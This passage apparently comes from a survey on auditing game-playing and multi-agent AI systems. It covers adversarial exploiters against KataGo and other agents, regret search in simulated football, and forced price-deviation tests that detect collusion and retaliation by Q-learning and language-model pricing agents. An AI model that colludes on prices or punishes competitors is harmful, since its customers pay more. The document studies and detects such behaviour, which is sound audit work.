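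Suppose a policy for rock-paper-scissors plays rock 50 per cent of the time, and paper and scissors 25 per cent each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the games, loses a quarter and draws the rest, so it gains 0.25 a game. Always playing rock gains 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors gains 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The policy's exploitability is the largest of these gains, 0.25. But an auditor who tried only rock and scissors would measure 0, the correct value for an even mixture of the three moves, which no opponent can exploit.

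The best response to a policy wins at least as much on average as any exploiter that a search finds, so the exploiter's average winnings are a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. High winnings therefore prove that the policy is weak, but if they are low, the policy may be sound or the search may have been poor.

The bound applies to an exploiter's true average, which the auditor has to estimate from games. If an auditor trains fifty exploiters with true win rates of 50 per cent and tests each one in 100 games, the one with the highest score will probably win about 61 per cent. The auditor should therefore test that exploiter again in new games before reporting its win rate.

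Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the highest possible exploitability, although the first is obviously better. They suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win.

### Learning a best response

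Calculating the exact best response requires going through every decision point in the game. This is barely feasible for the simplest two-player form of Texas hold'em poker, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about $10^{170}$.

Timbers and colleagues approximate the worst-case opponent by training an exploiter with reinforcement learning and search. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the result, and its search builds a tree of possible continuations. The search predicts replies using the audited policy itself, whereas a self-play program's search assumes that the opponent would choose moves as the program does. The exploiter can therefore find moves that would be terrible against a competent player but work against this policy. In card games, it can also use the policy to calculate how probable each hidden hand is, given the bets so far.

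Leduc poker and Liar's Dice are small enough to compute the exact answer, and with a neural network the method found between 86 and 97 per cent of it. The experiment also showed why a strong opponent isn't necessarily a good test. Agents trained on each game with advantage actor-critic for 100,000 episodes were slightly more exploitable than a player that acts at random. Yet in Leduc poker, a near-equilibrium player won only 30 per cent of what a best response would have won against the trained agent. An equilibrium strategy limits a player's own losses but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each move with equal probability only breaks even against a player who always shows rock.

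For a much larger form of poker with a restricted choice of bets, Timbers and colleagues used very simple policies whose exact figures they could calculate by hand. They compared their method with local best response, an older method that combines a shallow search with a poker-specific rule of thumb. The table gives an opponent's winnings, summed over the two seats, in units of the larger forced bet.

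| Fixed policy | Exact best response | Learned best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Local best response does well against the player who always calls because its rule of thumb assumes that behaviour. It does badly against random play, where winning the most requires looking several steps ahead. Both columns are lower bounds, so an auditor can take the larger of the two, which here is always within about 1 per cent of the exact figure. Running several kinds of search is therefore worthwhile even if one is better on average.

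An exploiter's failure to beat an agent does not show that the agent is robust. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero and attacked copies saved at different stages. The exploiter learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. Yet even the finished agent, using its full search, could not beat the standard chess program Stockfish above the fifth difficulty level. They think the exploiter failed against the later copies because it started from random play and never won, so it had nothing to learn from.

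In Go, the exploiter always found a way to win, although this took longer when the victim searched more. It won through a quirk of scoring, by playing on until the board was almost full. The victim then passed, which ended the game while the victim was behind under the computer rules. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones and given the victim the win. This is a real weakness if the agent will only ever play under the computer rules, but otherwise the exploiter has found a difference between the simulator and the game people play.

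### Attacks on KataGo

The best-known attacks of this type target the Go program KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), when it was the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns through self-play and chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

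Wang and colleagues' attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. A beginner loses every game against a superhuman opponent, the problem that had stopped the chess exploiter. They therefore trained each attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo first, then moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as it improved.

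The first successful attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Like the exploiter in the AlphaZero experiment, it won by getting its opponent to pass too early. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and repeated the attack.

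The next attacker beat KataGo on the board by luring it into losing a large, ring-shaped group of stones. It won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7 per cent) when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo used 10 million visits. Training the attacker took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

This attacker plays Go poorly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats amateurs. This cycle fits poorly with the spinning-top account of Czarnecki and colleagues, in which cycles become rare near the top of the skill range. By the definition in their convergence theorem, all three players must be in the same layer, which therefore extends from amateur level to well above the best humans. A tournament among strong programs would not have revealed the cycle, because nobody would have entered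 such a weak player.

The attack also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out by hand. Limiting how often outsiders can play against a program may therefore give little protection, since an attacker can practise on a similar program and then use the finished strategy against the target.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already introduced one of them, starting a small share of training games from hand-made positions based on the attack. The resulting versions never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues continued training an attacker against the December 2023 version, the attacker won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. The developer added positions from the new attacks to the training games, and another attacker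 still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

Another defence was a simulated arms race of nine rounds, in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They then trained new attackers against both defences.

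| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More hand-made positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The arms race shows most clearly how an audit could go wrong. With enough search, the final KataGo beat every attacker from the earlier rounds in almost all games. An auditor who tested it only against those attackers would have concluded that the problem was solved, but a new attacker still won 42 per cent of its games. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original, with differences a human player would hardly notice.

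The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. After the arms race, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker from an early starting point, using less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defended KataGo. The attacker won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. A report on such a test therefore has to include both the victim's search budget and the attacker's training budget, because the same program could look either safe or hopeless if only one were given.

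Changing the network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that shares its misjudgements. They suggest that a population method such as PSRO might find these attacks during training and remove the weakness, but they did not test this.

### How population-trained agents hold up

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested the idea in two small games. One main agent trained against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. This method is simpler than PBT because it doesn't copy or alter the opponents. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. The main agents trained for 25 million steps and the attackers for up to 50 million.

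Attackers overtook agents trained through self-play after fewer than 15 million steps on average, and needed almost twice as many against agents trained with 80 opponents. But every opponent trained for as long as the main agent, so this defence took 81 times as much training as the main agent alone. The attack therefore required roughly 60 per cent as much training as the self-play defence, but only about 1.5 per cent as much as the population defence. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, while results against the self-play agents worsened after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave attribute that decline to unstable training of the attackers.

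The population worked better in Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out by watching. Attackers needed at least as much training as their victims to gain an advantage, and two opponents protected the main agent as well as sixteen did. Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game has, and Simple Push has only a few.

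In Simple Push, an apparently harmless feature also created a weakness. Attackers found nothing to exploit in the original game. They succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other 50 different signals. The signals didn't affect the game or the score, so a perfect player would ignore them, but they could confuse the trained agents. An auditor should therefore let attackers control everything the agent can observe, even if it looks irrelevant.

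The best evidence of how exploitable the large population-trained systems are comes from human testers. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of Capture the Flag agents. Unlike the agents, the testers could talk to each other. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25 per cent of games and drew 6.3 per cent. In the main tournament, no human had beaten a pair of agents without an agent as a teammate.

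This was a good result for the agents, but the search was very short. At five minutes a game, twelve hours allow at most 144 games, while the agents had trained over 450,000 games. People are efficient attackers because they can spot a pattern from a few examples and plan how to use it, but they can't try thousands of odd strategies that will almost certainly fail. The test is evidence of what two skilled people could do in a day, but it provides little evidence about an exploiter with a training budget like the ones used against KataGo.

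AlphaStar is a more direct test of whether built-in exploiters make a population robust, because its league always had nine of them in training. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviews the published recordings of AlphaStar's games against people. It reports that top-league players easily beat AlphaStar with some uncommon strategies, such as the cannon rush, an early attack with gun towers built close to the opponent's base. It also reports that AlphaStar rarely sent units to scout its opponent, so it often failed to react in time.

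To find out why the exploiters had not fixed this, Huang and colleagues built their own version of AlphaStar and trained it for ten days. Its exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent because their search had become too weak, even though the agent still had weaknesses. When the researchers matched the agent against every saved player from its own league and from a second league that used an improved method, it won 70 per cent of games on average but only 1 per cent against its most difficult opponent.

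The improved method has some exploiters practise build orders with which the main agent already wins often, to find flaws in how it carries them out. Others practise build orders that the main agent has hardly explored. The agents also learn to predict the opponent's strategy and receive a reward for scouting. After ten days of this training, the main agent won 44 per cent of games against its most difficult opponent and 84 per cent on average. These comparisons used one race and one map, and the ten-day copy of AlphaStar had much less training than the original.

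Three professional players then each played 20 games against a version that had trained for 50 days, and were encouraged to try different strategies. The agent won ten, twelve and ten of the games. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness, because nobody found a strategy that beat it consistently. However, the agent led all three players early on, and its win rate fell as they learned more about it. The two players who finished level must therefore have won more than half of their later games, and the agent might have done worse in a longer series.

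These studies support a modest version of the claim, that training against exploiters makes agents better. In the AlphaStar experiments of Vinyals and colleagues, exploiters greatly improved a league's results against other leagues, and Huang and colleagues show that better exploiters help more. But the exploiters used the same learning algorithm as the agents they attacked, started from the same imitation of human play, and had limited time, so they are likely to miss the same weaknesses repeatedly. They also stop being an independent test once the main agent has trained against them. An auditor needs new attackers, preferably with a different starting point and more training than the built-in exploiters had.

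### Searching for bad situations

An exploiter usually settles on the first weakness that wins reliably, so an auditor who trains one may find a single flaw and miss many others. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, MADRID, which keeps the players fixed and searches for starting situations in which the agent makes mistakes.

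They applied it to TiZero, a system that had trained for 45 days on simulated football with eleven players a side. A situation is a position for the ball and for each of the 20 outfield players. To judge whether TiZero plays a situation badly, the method needs something to compare it with. Samvelyan and colleagues used 51 reference policies, consisting of 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple scripted bots. If $V^\theta(A, B)$ is team A's average result against team B from situation $\theta$, with 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 for no goal, they estimate TiZero's regret as

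$$V^\theta(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V^\theta(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero})$$

Suppose a scripted bot takes over the attacking team and scores against TiZero in three attempts out of four, while TiZero never scores against itself from the same position. The estimated regret is 0.75. The bot may be a much worse player overall, but TiZero had a better option in this situation. An even better policy might score every time, so the estimate is also a lower bound on the true regret.

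The search divides the pitch into 160 areas and stores one situation for each combination of ball area and reference policy, 8,160 in all. It repeatedly takes a stored situation, moves the ball and players slightly at random, and measures the regret again. If the regret is higher than that of the situation stored for the new ball area and the same reference policy, the new situation replaces it. Because each area is stored separately, a large failure in front of one goal can't replace a smaller one in midfield.

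Samvelyan and colleagues found that TiZero was ineffective close to the opposing goal, made mistakes with the offside rule, and sometimes scored own goals. *Grandmaster*-style ratings would not have revealed these weaknesses, since TiZero had beaten earlier systems by a large margin. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents the same findings and argues that the method can be adapted to other kinds of systems.

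Each regret estimate uses only four repetitions, and a team that scores half the time will score in all four about once in sixteen tries. A search that keeps the highest estimate will collect some of these lucky results, so an auditor should repeat the stored situations many more times. Random player positions may also create situations that no real match would reach. The mistakes are still informative about TiZero's off-path behaviour, but not about how often it would make them in a normal match.

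Sometimes an auditor already knows which behaviour is unwanted and needs to find out whether anything will cause it. *When Cooperation Must Change* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies this for teams that have learned a habit their operators now want to remove. The agents trained for cooperative tasks without a population, but its test would work for any policy.

The auditor first defines the behaviour precisely enough for a program to recognise it. One example is that some agent blocks a doorway and a different agent passes through it within $k$ steps:

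$$\Diamond\left[\exists\, i \neq j : \mathrm{Block}(i, \text{door}) \wedge \Diamond_{\leq k}\, \mathrm{Pass}(j, \text{door})\right]$$

The symbol $\Diamond$ means "at some point", and $\Diamond_{\leq k}$ means "within $k$ steps". The letters $i$ and $j$ stand for any two agents, so the definition still applies if they swap roles. The program then counts how often the behaviour occurs in a range of contexts $\mathcal{V}$, with unfamiliar partners, different starting positions, new layouts and exchanged roles. The result is the highest rate in any of them:

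$$\text{worst-case elicitation rate} = \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{V}} \Pr(\text{behaviour occurs in context } \nu)$$

The table compares this with the rate in ordinary play, before and after Wu and colleagues edited the agents to remove the habit. In Passage, robots pass through a narrow gap. In Flocking, the unwanted habit is that one robot leads and the rest follow. The combat task comes from StarCraft.

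| Task | Ordinary rate before | Worst-case rate before | Ordinary rate after | Worst-case rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 34% | 76% | 21% | 34% |
| Flocking | 36% | 79% | 16% | 22% |
| Combat | 47% | 88% | 14% | 50% |

In all three tasks, an auditor who watched only ordinary play would have underestimated by about half how often the habit could appear. The edit looks most successful in the combat task if we compare rates in ordinary play, but even there at least one context brought out the habit half the time.

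A worst-case rate covers only the contexts in the test. When Wu and colleagues exchanged the robots' identities in Flocking after the edit, the rate rose from 22 to 29 per cent. A rate of zero can also be misleading, because agents that accomplish nothing can't show the unwanted behaviour. In three other tasks, several competing methods reduced the worst-case rate to zero, but the teams also stopped earning any reward. The auditor therefore has to measure task performance alongside the behaviour, and run enough trials to make a zero meaningful. If the behaviour never occurs in 300 trials in one context, its true rate there could still be 1 per cent.

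## Forcing deviations in copies of a running system

An exploiter shows how a policy can lose, but agents can also do harm when none of them loses. If two pricing agents both charge far more than competition would allow, both profit at their customers' expense. The collusion index that Luo and colleagues used measures how close the sellers' profits come to a monopoly's, but not what keeps profits at that level, which depends on how each seller would react to a price cut by the other. If neither ever cuts its price, that reaction is off-path behaviour, and watching them for longer won't reveal it, so an auditor has to make one of them cut its price.

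### Three reasons for a high price

Economists define collusion by the strategies competitors use. Members of a cartel keep prices high to share monopoly profits, and they punish any member that undercuts the others to win customers. The cartel lasts only if the punishment is severe enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 1 per unit and both charge 2 in every period. They may be running a cartel, in which each would answer a price cut with cuts of its own. They may both be deterred, each having learned in training that cutting its price brings retaliation, though neither would itself retaliate. Or each may habitually charge twice its cost, whatever the other does. The price records are the same in all three cases. A new competitor could undercut deterred or habitual sellers and keep the customers, but would start a price war with a cartel. *Is Anyone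 Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) adds that an enforced cartel needs a different remedy from prices that are high because agents misread their market.

Statistics on past prices can't reliably separate these cases. In an earlier study of language models as sellers, Fish and colleagues measured how much a firm's price followed its rival's previous price and took a positive coefficient as evidence of punishment. But a firm that cares only about its current profit also lowers its price when its rival does. When Tran and Yu told sellers run by gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, to maximise profit in the current period alone, the coefficient was 0.21, twice the figure for GPT-4 in the earlier study. If both sellers charge exactly 2 in every period, the coefficient can't be estimated because prices don't vary.

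### Pricing algorithms that punish

The deviation test became well known through Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who let Q-learning algorithms set prices against one another in a simulated market. In the two-firm version, the firms choose prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the same time in each period, and firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

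The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price (the single-period Nash equilibrium) is 1.473, and the monopoly price (which maximises the firms' joint profit) is 1.925. The price index has the same form as Luo and colleagues' collusion index but uses prices instead of profits, so it is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

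Each algorithm picks from 15 prices and remembers only what both firms charged in the previous period. It chooses at random at first, then less and less often, and after a million periods about 2 per cent of its choices are random.

Calvano and colleagues found that the algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. After a deviation, the algorithms went through a limited phase of punishment and then gradually returned to cooperation. This also happened when the firms had unequal costs or demand, when the number of firms changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

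Tran and Yu repeated the two-firm experiment with 100 pairs of algorithms, each trained for 2.5 million periods. They then made one firm charge its most profitable price for a single period. In the next period, the other firm cut its price by about 1.3 times as much as the first firm had. Over 16 periods, the deviation cost the first firm 87% of what it would earn in one period of competition.

Forcing a firm to raise its price by 10 per cent, rather than lower it, also led the other firm to cut its price, by about 1.26 times the rise. A cartel would have no reason to punish a member for charging more, since that sends customers to the others. Epivent and Lambin had already reported such price wars in 2024. These algorithms therefore seem to react to any departure from the prices they settled on, and economists disagree about whether this is collusion or a by-product of how the algorithms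 learn. Tran and Yu count any reaction that makes undercutting unprofitable as enforcement, whatever rule produces it. This seems right for predicting prices, because a seller that undercuts will lose money whether or not the reaction is meant as punishment. The reaction is less convincing as evidence that the algorithms learned to punish cheating in particular.

### Comparing two copies of one market

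A price that falls after a forced cut may have fallen for unrelated reasons, especially if the agents are language models, which choose their answers partly at random. To account for this, Tran and Yu save the market's state, including each agent's history and notes, and run two copies from it with the same random draws. One copy continues as before. In the other, they replace one agent's price for a single period and then let the market continue. Because the draws are the same, the agents should act identically in both copies until they react to the changed price.

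Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the auditor makes one of them charge 1.63, a cut of 10 per cent. In the untouched copy, the rival charges 1.81 again in the next period. If it charges 1.63 in the altered copy, it has matched the full cut of 0.18, so the response is 1. If it still charges 1.81, the response is 0.

The demand formula gives the deviator's profit in each case. The table expresses it in units of one period's profit under competition and assumes that the deviator returns to 1.81 after the cut.

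| | Deviator's price | Rival's price | Deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cut | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.47 |
| Period of the cut | 1.63 | 1.81 | 1.65 |
| Next period, rival matches | 1.81 | 1.63 | 1.03 |
| Next period, rival ignores the cut | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.47 |

The deviator gains 0.18 from the cut at first, and keeps that gain if the rival ignores it. If the rival matches the cut for one period, the deviator then loses 0.44, or 0.42 after discounting by a factor of 0.95, for a net loss of 0.24.

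A response above 0 isn't enough to show punishment, because when one firm lowers its price, the other's most profitable price also falls. At a price of 1.81, a firm that maximised only its current profit would match 43 per cent of the cut, lowering its own price to about 1.73, and the cut would roughly break even. Tran and Yu calculate this baseline for each test. They call a response punishment only if it is clearly above the baseline and the deviation is not profitable.

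### Placebos, changes of scale and known punishers

The audit also includes placebos, agents that have no reason to collude or no one to collude with. One placebo checks an apparent case of punishment by GPT-5.2, which Tran and Yu prompted to set prices but did not train. In two of eight sessions, a pair of GPT-5.2 sellers reached cartel-like prices. In one of these, both charged 1.81, and whenever one was forced to cut its price by 10 per cent, the other matched the cut almost exactly. Tran and Yu then rebuilt that session with the same prices, history and written plans, but told the model that only the current period's profit counted. The average response fell from 0.99 to 0.40, close to the baseline of 0.43, even though the written plan still included an instruction to match cuts.

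The deviator lost about the same amount in both versions, 0.28 and 0.29, partly because its own later prices also changed, so the size of the response is better evidence here than the deviator's profit. The models' text is poor evidence on its own, because other pricing models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

Placebos also showed that a group of Q-learning traders only appeared to collude. Tran and Yu put the traders in a standard model of financial trading in which a few traders know what an asset is worth, and their own orders move the price against them. A cartel would trade less than competitors do. On an index with 0 for competition and 1 for a cartel, the traders scored 0.86, which looks like strong collusion. But when one trader was aggressive for a period, the others didn't react, and the deviation was profitable.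 The placebo traders, trained to care only about the current period, had no reason to fear punishment, yet they scored even higher, at 1.24. The high scores came from a learning error. Random price movements sometimes made a large order look bad, and the algorithm then stopped trying it. When the updates also estimated what the untried orders would have earned, the index fell to −0.10.

For another check, the auditor changes the units. If someone multiplies every price and cost in the pricing game by ten, every equilibrium keeps the same price index, whether it is competitive or collusive. An agent that follows a rule about particular numbers will have a different index. Trading works the same way with market depth, the volume of random orders from uninformed traders, because all sensible orders grow in proportion to it. If two traders instead always order $b$ units per unit of value, then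 at depth $s$ their index is

$$\Delta(s) = 4\left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,b}{s}\right)$$

With $b = 0.88$, the index is −6.0 at a depth of 0.5, −1.0 at a depth of 1 and 1.5 at a depth of 2. Tran and Yu measured −5.1, −1.2 and 1.4 for two traders run by Qwen3-8B, another open language model. The index would make the same pair look very competitive at a depth of 0.5 and more collusive than a cartel at a depth of 2, even though the pair hardly responded to the market.

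Finally, the auditor has to know that the test can detect punishment. Tran and Yu instructed some sellers to punish cuts, and those sellers responded at 1.72 per unit, far above the baseline. The test worked less well when instructed traders could see only the total of all orders, including the random ones. They often punished when nobody had deviated, and their average response to a real deviation was too small to distinguish from zero. When agents can hardly tell that someone has deviated, failing to find punishment is weak evidence that there is none.

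### What agents learned from their training rivals

The most important experiments for predicting trained strategies begin with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Before training, it charged far more than a monopolist would and earned only 13 per cent of the competitive profit. Tran and Yu trained it in sessions of 16 periods with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's later profits with the average over a group of eight parallel sessions. In the main runs, the agent trained against one of three kinds of rival:

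- copies of itself, as in ordinary self-play;
- a scripted tit-for-tat player that charged whatever the agent had charged in the previous period;
- a scripted cheater that usually charged the monopoly price but, in about half the periods, cut it by 10 to 25 per cent.

They then paired each finished agent with a copy of itself and forced one copy to cut its price by 10 per cent. The table shows results from the first seed for each rival. The profit index is 0 for competition and 1 for a monopoly, and the last column is in units of one period's competitive profit.

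| Training rival | Price index | Profit index | Response to cut | Deviator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own copies | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Cheater | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Through self-play, the agent learned to add a fixed markup of 0.50 to its cost, regardless of its rival's price. This was close to the competitive markup of 0.47. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, the agent still added 0.50, although the competitive markup was now 4.73, and its price index fell to −0.94. Its copies never systematically deviated during training, so it had no incentive to make its price depend on theirs.

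Agents trained against tit-for-tat and agents trained against the cheater both ended up charging 2, twice their cost, when paired with their own copies. At that price each firm sells to exactly a third of the customers. The two groups earned almost the same profits, but the tit-for-tat-trained agents kept their prices high only because they had learned in training that the rival would answer a price cut with its own. Tit-for-tat never cuts first, so these agents had never needed to respond to a cut. When one of their copies was forced to cut its price, it kept the gain in all three seeds.

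The cheater gave the agent it trained with plenty of practice in responding to price cuts. It usually returned to the monopoly price after a cut, whether or not the agent had responded, so matching a cut was immediately profitable. The agent learned to copy its rival's last price, which is a tit-for-tat strategy. Nobody rewarded the agent for maintaining a cartel, but two agents that use this strategy can enforce one.

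Tran and Yu also put a cheater-trained agent and a tit-for-tat-trained agent in the same market. Both charged 2. When the tit-for-tat-trained agent cut its price, the cheater-trained agent matched the cut and made it unprofitable, but the tit-for-tat-trained agent did not respond to a cut by the cheater-trained agent. The test can therefore identify which agent in a pair is the enforcer, even when the two have always charged the same price.

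### How fragile the enforcement was

In four of the nine seeds trained against the cheater, the copies kept prices high and a 10 per cent price cut lost money. In three, they kept prices high and matched the cut, but the cut was still profitable. In the other two, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. With only nine runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of seeds that enforce high prices, as the first four did, is 14 to 79 per cent.

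Enforcement was also weak where it existed. The agents charged more than the monopoly price, so a small joint reduction raised their profits. If both firms cut their price from 2.00 to 1.96, for example, each earns about 1 per cent more. Cuts of 2 per cent were profitable even when the rival matched them, while cuts of 20 per cent lost money. Cuts of 10 per cent were close to the threshold, so the details of the test could change the result.

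One such detail is when the test ends. Suppose each agent copies the other's last price. If one agent, the deviator, cuts its price from 2.00 to 1.80, the two then take turns charging the lower price. By Tran and Yu's figures, the deviator gains 0.395 in each period when its price is lower and loses 0.434 in each period when its rival's is. At a discount factor of 0.95, the cut gains 0.20 over nine periods, because the deviator has the lower price in the ninth. Adding a tenth period turns this into a loss of 0.07, and if the exchange never ends, the loss is 0.18. Some of the main audit's results are close enough to zero for this to matter. An auditor should report the result for several test lengths, including at least one odd and one even.

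A stronger response than matching was available in training, but the agents didn't learn it. When an agent answered a cheat with a price well below both the cheater's price and the competitive price, the cheater didn't cheat again for ten periods. Such a price war cost 27 per cent of a period's competitive profit, but fighting one after every cheat would have earned 5 per cent more over a session than matching. In each of the nine seeds, the agents tried this response between 5 and 23 times in about 40,000 answers, too few to learn from. Q-learning algorithms, which try every price, learned to fight price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about thirty times as much experience.

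Tran and Yu then forced the price war into training by replacing one in ten responses to a cheat with a war and crediting the agent as if it had chosen the war. Agents in all four seeds learned to start wars themselves, but in three seeds the copies did so only in situations like those in training. In one of these three seeds, a 20 per cent cut from the monopoly price set off a war that cost the deviator 3.95 times the competitive profit. From a price of 2, where the copies normally settled, a 20 per cent cut cost the deviator only 0.74 times the competitive profit because the rival just matched the cut.

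In another seed, the response to a price cut depended on when it was made. The agents could see the number of the current period, and their training sessions had lasted only 16 periods. After both firms had charged 2 for a while, a 20 per cent cut in period 3 started a price war, whereas the other agent only matched the same cut in period 51. An auditor who tested only one of these periods would have mischaracterised the agent's strategy.

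### From pairs to populations

Each agent in these experiments learned in a two-firm market against copies of itself or a scripted rival, not as part of a larger population. Tran and Yu say population-based training might lead to strategies they did not observe. The results still suggest what an auditor should look for in a larger population.

An agent's reaction to a price cut depended on whether it had encountered cuts in training. In a population, the other members determine whether it does. If they all settle early on high prices, no agent practices responding to cuts, and the final agents may be deterred or habitual. A population that keeps old policies, as PSRO and AlphaStar's league do, may continue to include opponents that undercut, and so may be more likely to produce enforcers, though this prediction is untested.

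Enforcement could also fade during training without any change in prices. Tran and Yu took one cheater-trained agent that enforced high prices and gave it 50 more rounds of self-play. Its copies always charged the same price, so training had nothing to reward or discourage. Afterward, the copies still matched a price cut at first, but the effect died out and the cut became slightly profitable. An audit of an early snapshot may therefore be wrong about the final agent, even if all the market data look the same.

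Selection by profit would not reliably separate these agents either. During training, one of the two seeds whose copies collapsed into a price war had set prices, responded to cheating and earned profits like the others. If PBT copied that agent across the population, the problem might first appear when its descendants met. An auditor testing each of 30 agents against every agent, including its own copy, would have to force deviations in 900 combinations of deviator and responder, each in several market states. With more than two firms in the market, there would be even more combinations.

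### Choosing the deviation

When agents set prices, a cut is an obvious deviation to test, but other relationships need a broader choice of deviations. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) provides twenty simulated relationships in which agents both cooperate and compete, some modelled on real cases such as the Samsung–Sony joint venture in LCD screens. Each agent's action is a single number, so it is easy to force a small or large departure. The package also includes 101 policies that each repeat one fixed action, spread along the range of possible levels of cooperation.

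Pant and Yu's behavioural audit has a static response-surface part and a temporal deviation part. A response surface maps each situation to the action a trained agent chooses, which can distinguish an agent with one fixed action from one that copies its partner. A temporal deviation test follows the consequences of a departure over time, which an auditor would need to do to detect an echo or a delayed punishment. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms with seven seeds in every environment and reward setting, and released 1,116 files of audit data. These data could help establish whether a reaction is typical of an algorithm or peculiar to one run.

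### What cloning requires and leaves out

Cloning requires access to everything that influences the agents: the state of the market, their memories and the random numbers that determine their answers. Tran and Yu tested how closely their copies matched by running pairs without a deviation. When they ran Qwen3-8B on their own computers, the copies agreed in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. With a model accessed through OpenAI's service, which doesn't guarantee that the same seed will produce the same answer, they agreed in only 23 to 45 per cent. The extra noise didn't bias the average response, but it makes small responses harder to detect.

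An auditor of commercial pricing software usually can't copy the customers or the competitors. Tran and Yu suggest testing the agent in a replica of its market, or forcing deviations in some real markets and comparing those markets with similar ones. A replica may leave out something the agent reacts to. Forcing deviations in real markets avoids this problem, but it affects actual customers and gives less precise results.

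An auditor copying a running system has to reproduce its prompt as well. When Tran and Yu added a line to the prompt giving a reference price of 1.34, twelve of the nineteen trained Qwen3-0.6B policies they tested held that price instead of their learned one. Changing the currency also broke up some of the apparent cartels. A finding that an agent enforces high prices is therefore established only for the prompt and price scale used in the test.

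The main tests force one firm to deviate for one period, so they can miss a strategy that tolerates a single price cut but punishes three in a row, or one that ignores small deviations. Tran and Yu saw the latter with traders instructed to follow a cartel agreement and punish only clear breaches. A small deviation drew a weak response and was still profitable, while a larger one drew a stronger response and led to a large loss. The tests also don't cover a slow decline in prices over many periods, or two firms in a larger market that start undercutting together.

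## Inspecting trained networks and recorded play

An auditor can force only the deviations that somebody thinks of. The auditor can get ideas for other tests from the activations in an agent's network during play and from recordings of its past games.

### Linear probes

The Capture the Flag agents' networks carry information between steps in a list of numbers called the hidden state, $\mathbf{h}$. A linear probe tests whether a simple formula can recover a particular fact from those numbers.

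To build one, an auditor picks a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the teammate have the flag?", and records the hidden state at many moments along with the correct answer from the game engine. A fitting procedure then looks for a weight for each number, $\mathbf{w}$, and a constant, $b$, so that the formula

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

comes as close as possible to the correct answers. Finally, the auditor tests the formula on games that were not part of the fitting. The agent's own network stays the same throughout.

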